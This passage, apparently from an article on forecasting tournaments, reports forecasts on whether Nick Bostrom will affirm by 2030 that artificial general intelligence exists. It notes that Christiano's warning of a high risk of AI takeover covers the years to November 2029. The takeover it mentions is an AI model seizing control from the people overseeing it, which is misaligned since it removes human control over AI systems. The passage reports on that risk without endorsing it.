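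The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists gave it 9 per cent. Christiano's warning of a high risk of AI takeover covers the three years to November 2029, so the 2030 results will arrive too late to help anyone decide whether to believe him.
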